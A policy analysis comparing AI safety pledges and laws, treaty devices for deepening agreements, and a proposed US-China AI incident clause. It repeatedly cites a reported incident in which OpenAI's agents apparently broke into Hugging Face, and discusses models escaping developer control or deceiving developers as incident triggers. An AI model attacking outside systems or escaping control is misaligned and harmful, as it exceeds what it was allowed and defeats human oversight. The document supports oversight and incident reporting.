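| Element | Seoul pledge | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
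|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework, at least in summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | No; legislators removed it |
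| Outside evaluation | Optional | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| Withholding a model that is too dangerous | Promised | Promised | No | No; legislators removed it |

The core of the Seoul pledge reappears in all three later texts. The two state laws made it enforceable and added deadlines for reporting incidents. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Companies still write these frameworks and can revise them, but violating one is now illegal.

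Legislators left out the Seoul promise that would matter most in a race, which was to withhold a model whose risks are too high. An early version of the RAISE Act would have required this, and California's bill briefly required an outside evaluator, but legislators removed both requirements. The previous California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this shutdown requirement.

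The American laws also cover few models. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. CSIS found only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above that level in Epoch AI's public estimates in May 2026. It found about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the EU's rules would cover. Epoch doesn't have figures for every model, so the true numbers are probably higher.

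SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although another provision covers some models that deceive their developers. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. If other states copy this definition, the lock-in that CSIS describes will make it harder to extend the law to such break-ins.

### Did the pledges cause the laws?

The timing suggests that pledges and laws both followed company practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Legislators introduced SB 1047 three months before the summit, and the bill already required a written safety protocol. The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from Biden's executive order of October 2023.

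CSIS attributes the similarity to what it calls coevolution. The same few companies and many of the same experts advised legislators everywhere. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the group that drafted part of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and a report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Given this overlap, the texts would likely be similar even if no legislator had read the Seoul pledge.

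Legislators kept the duties to write frameworks and assess risks, which companies were already doing. Industry opposed compulsory outside evaluation, and legislators dropped it from the bills in California and New York. CSIS thinks industry opposition probably also explains why states rejected a duty to withhold dangerous models, although many of the companies had promised at Seoul to withhold them.

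The pledges may still have helped indirectly. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, every leading American developer had published a framework, partly because of the Seoul deadline, so requiring one added little burden. Thin agreements seem to have made it easier to pass a law requiring what developers already did, but there is much less evidence that they made it easier to pass one that went further.

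### Did the Accord hold back a federal law?

No federal AI law was about to pass when the White House Accord was signed, so the accord can't have displaced one. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported on 14 September, two weeks before the signing, that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Lee and Hedlin name two stalled bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act. The administration had opposed strict rules since 2025, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

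The AI order that Trump signed in June is a better example of a voluntary scheme taking the place of a stricter one. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the White House considered an order requiring models with serious security implications to be "proven safe" before release, in the words of Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett. Under the order Trump signed instead, companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It explicitly rejected compulsory licensing. No draft of a stricter order is public, so it is hard to say how close the White House came to issuing one.

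The Accord may have caused some delay in setting binding limits. At the signing, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It will report within 120 days, or by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Members of Congress who prefer to wait can cite the pending report or the Accord's first deadlines as a reason.

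But the Accord hasn't ended the demand for a law. Anthropic signed it and asked for a much stricter law two months later. A law is more likely than it was in September, now that Democrats have won both houses, so any delay the Accord causes would do more harm. If the new Congress takes up a bill in January and members argue that the Accord needs time to work, that will be good evidence that it is holding legislation back.

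A mild federal law could do more to replace stricter rules than a pledge could. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two representatives published in June, contains much the same core duties as the state laws. It would also block states from regulating AI development for three years, which could suspend stricter rules such as the compulsory evaluations in Illinois.

### Terms that can deepen

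Whether a thin agreement becomes stricter depends partly on how negotiators write it. They have at least six ways to let its terms deepen.

| Device | How it works | Problem it helps with | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The parties must reconsider the terms on fixed dates | Fast change | They meet and change nothing |
| Technical annex | The parties can update lists, numbers and tests without a new treaty | Fast change, poor measurability | One party blocks every update |
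| Trigger clause | A duty begins when a stated event occurs | Fast change | The parties dispute whether it occurred |
| Reporting duty | Each party must disclose stated facts by a deadline | Weak verification | The reports are late, empty or false |
| Expiry date | The agreement lapses unless the parties renew it | Fast change, unknown costs | It lapses while relations are bad |
| Reserved benefits | Only parties that comply get certain goods or information | Weak verification | Outsiders find another supplier |

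Annexes suit AI particularly well, because the details that go out of date are mostly numbers, tests and counting rules. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its numerical limits through adjustments, without ratifying anything new. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of controlled chemicals in a similar way. After attackers in Britain used a Novichok nerve agent in 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to the strictest list, without renegotiating the ban itself. The change took effect in June 2020.

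An AI agreement could likewise keep its list of tests, or its method of counting training compute, in an annex that a joint technical committee reviews every six months. This would address Christian Ruhl's warning in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Homeland Security News Wire) that measures tied to current capabilities will stay relevant for only a few months. But it wouldn't help where no good test exists.

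A trigger clause lets a government accept a duty that imposes no burden until a specified event occurs. For example, two governments could agree that if a model escapes its developer's control, each will suspend training of similar models until experts from both have met. This is easier to sign than a pause that begins now, but a government that regrets signing can deny that the event happened. The trigger should therefore be something outsiders can also see, such as a break-in with a victim outside the company.

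Expiry dates reassure governments that worry about unforeseen burdens, and they force a decision about renewal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. But New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. An expiry date is much safer for a thin agreement than for a deep one, because less is lost if a thin agreement lapses.

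Reserving benefits for governments that grant access helps where inspectors can't see enough. A government that refuses access can lose benefits such as AI chips or warnings about new attacks, even if nobody can prove a violation. The United States has more of these benefits to offer than China does, so Beijing might see the arrangement as a way to control China.

Penalties are not on the list, and governments often leave them out of agreements. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) found provisions for punishment in 33 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements, but in only 17 percent of the security agreements. She argues that governments sometimes omit them deliberately because they expect to punish violations informally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provision for punishment, although the temptation to break it is strong.

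A written penalty can also have little effect. Koremenos counts the Biological Weapons Convention as having one because members can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A missing penalty is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is empty. A more useful test is whether the parties would notice a breach and have some way to respond.

### An incident clause in two versions

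The US-China incident channel is a good place to try these devices because its text is so far a single sentence. In September the two governments agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, which quotes the wording from both. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly stronger version in November, in which each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough at the Shenzhen summit, though by the Chinese account they pledged more cooperation on AI.

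The table sets the September text beside a stronger clause that negotiators could write with existing proposals.

| Term | September text | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents", undefined | A model enters an outside computer system without permission, escapes its developer's control, helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or has its weights stolen |
| Deadline | None | 72 hours after the developer discovers the incident, or 24 hours if it is still going on |
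| Recipient | Not named | A staffed office in each foreign ministry, with technical experts on call |
| Content | Not stated | What happened and when, which systems it affected, whether it has stopped, and how to recognise and contain it; no model weights or source code |
| Review | None | A meeting every six months, an annex of triggers that the two sides can update, and expiry after three years unless they renew |
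| Domestic reporting | None | Each government requires its developers to report to it within 24 hours |

The triggers come mainly from two proposals. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes escalating immediately if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone takes its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. Waiting for confirmed harm may leave little time to act. The GCSP article adds autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm. The triggers should exclude deliberate attacks by either government, as Karson and Koh recommend, because no government will use the channel to announce one.

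A low threshold makes the clause easier to check. Suppose half of all serious incidents eventually become public. A government that conceals one has a 50 percent chance of keeping it secret. If the threshold is low enough to cover four incidents and the government conceals them all, its chance of keeping all four secret is only about 6 percent (0.5⁴), assuming each becomes public independently of the others. If the clause covers only disasters, there may be one incident in several years, which gives each government little chance to learn whether the other is honest. The disadvantage of a low threshold is that both governments would have to disclose more.

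The GCSP article proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, which matches New York's rule for companies. In the stronger clause, the 72 hours run from the company's discovery to the warning abroad. If the company and its government each had 72 hours, the warning could take six days.

Negotiators also have to decide when the 72 hours start. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the 72 hours ran from the end of the attack, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. If they ran from the discovery, Washington would have had to tell Beijing by 23 July. Counting from discovery gives companies a reason not to investigate closely, so the 72 hours should also start when a victim publicly reports an attack that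 a developer has good reason to think its model carried out.

Three days is still too long if one country might mistake a runaway model for an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* includes such a mistake among the situations the proposed system could cover. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. The stronger clause allows 24 hours for a first warning, but officials should send it sooner if they can.

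Existing lines between the United States and China are too slow for these warnings. Karson and Koh report that setting up a call on the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. They suggest that the State Department receive the warnings with help from the US government's AI testing centre, and that the Chinese foreign ministry do so with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models there. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted when relations worsen.

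Domestic reporting is the most demanding part. Paul Triolo's point that each government must first learn of incidents from its own companies applies to both. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Reports under the California and New York laws go to state authorities. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries and found that 60 percent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products.

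The September text is thin for both governments. The stronger one would probably require a new law in the United States, so negotiators might have to leave domestic reporting for a second stage. Karson and Koh would not wait for domestic reporting before opening a channel. They accept that poor information at home could cause confusion, but argue that a channel also takes time to build. The two governments could open it now, share what they know, and agree on a date by which each will require its companies to report. Triolo is right that the channel needs domestic reporting to work well, but the reporting doesn't have to come first.

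Karson and Koh would also keep all notifications voluntary, so that neither side fears a trap. This would make the clause easier to sign, but a government could withhold a warning without breaking it. A compromise would be to keep notification voluntary for the first year and make it mandatory after the first two reviews, unless either side objects.

The hardest objection is that China might not disclose a disaster. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects, based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, that it would "shut the door rather than share what happened", as the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports. American officials would also be tempted to stay silent if an incident embarrassed a leading company. No wording can prevent this, but at each six-monthly review both governments would have to go through the incidents that became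 public without a warning and explain why there was none.

The two governments could begin with incidents that are already public. Experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents would show that both were serious about the channel. Discussing the Hugging Face break-in would reveal few secrets, and each side would see how the other describes an incident before having to rely on such a report in an emergency.
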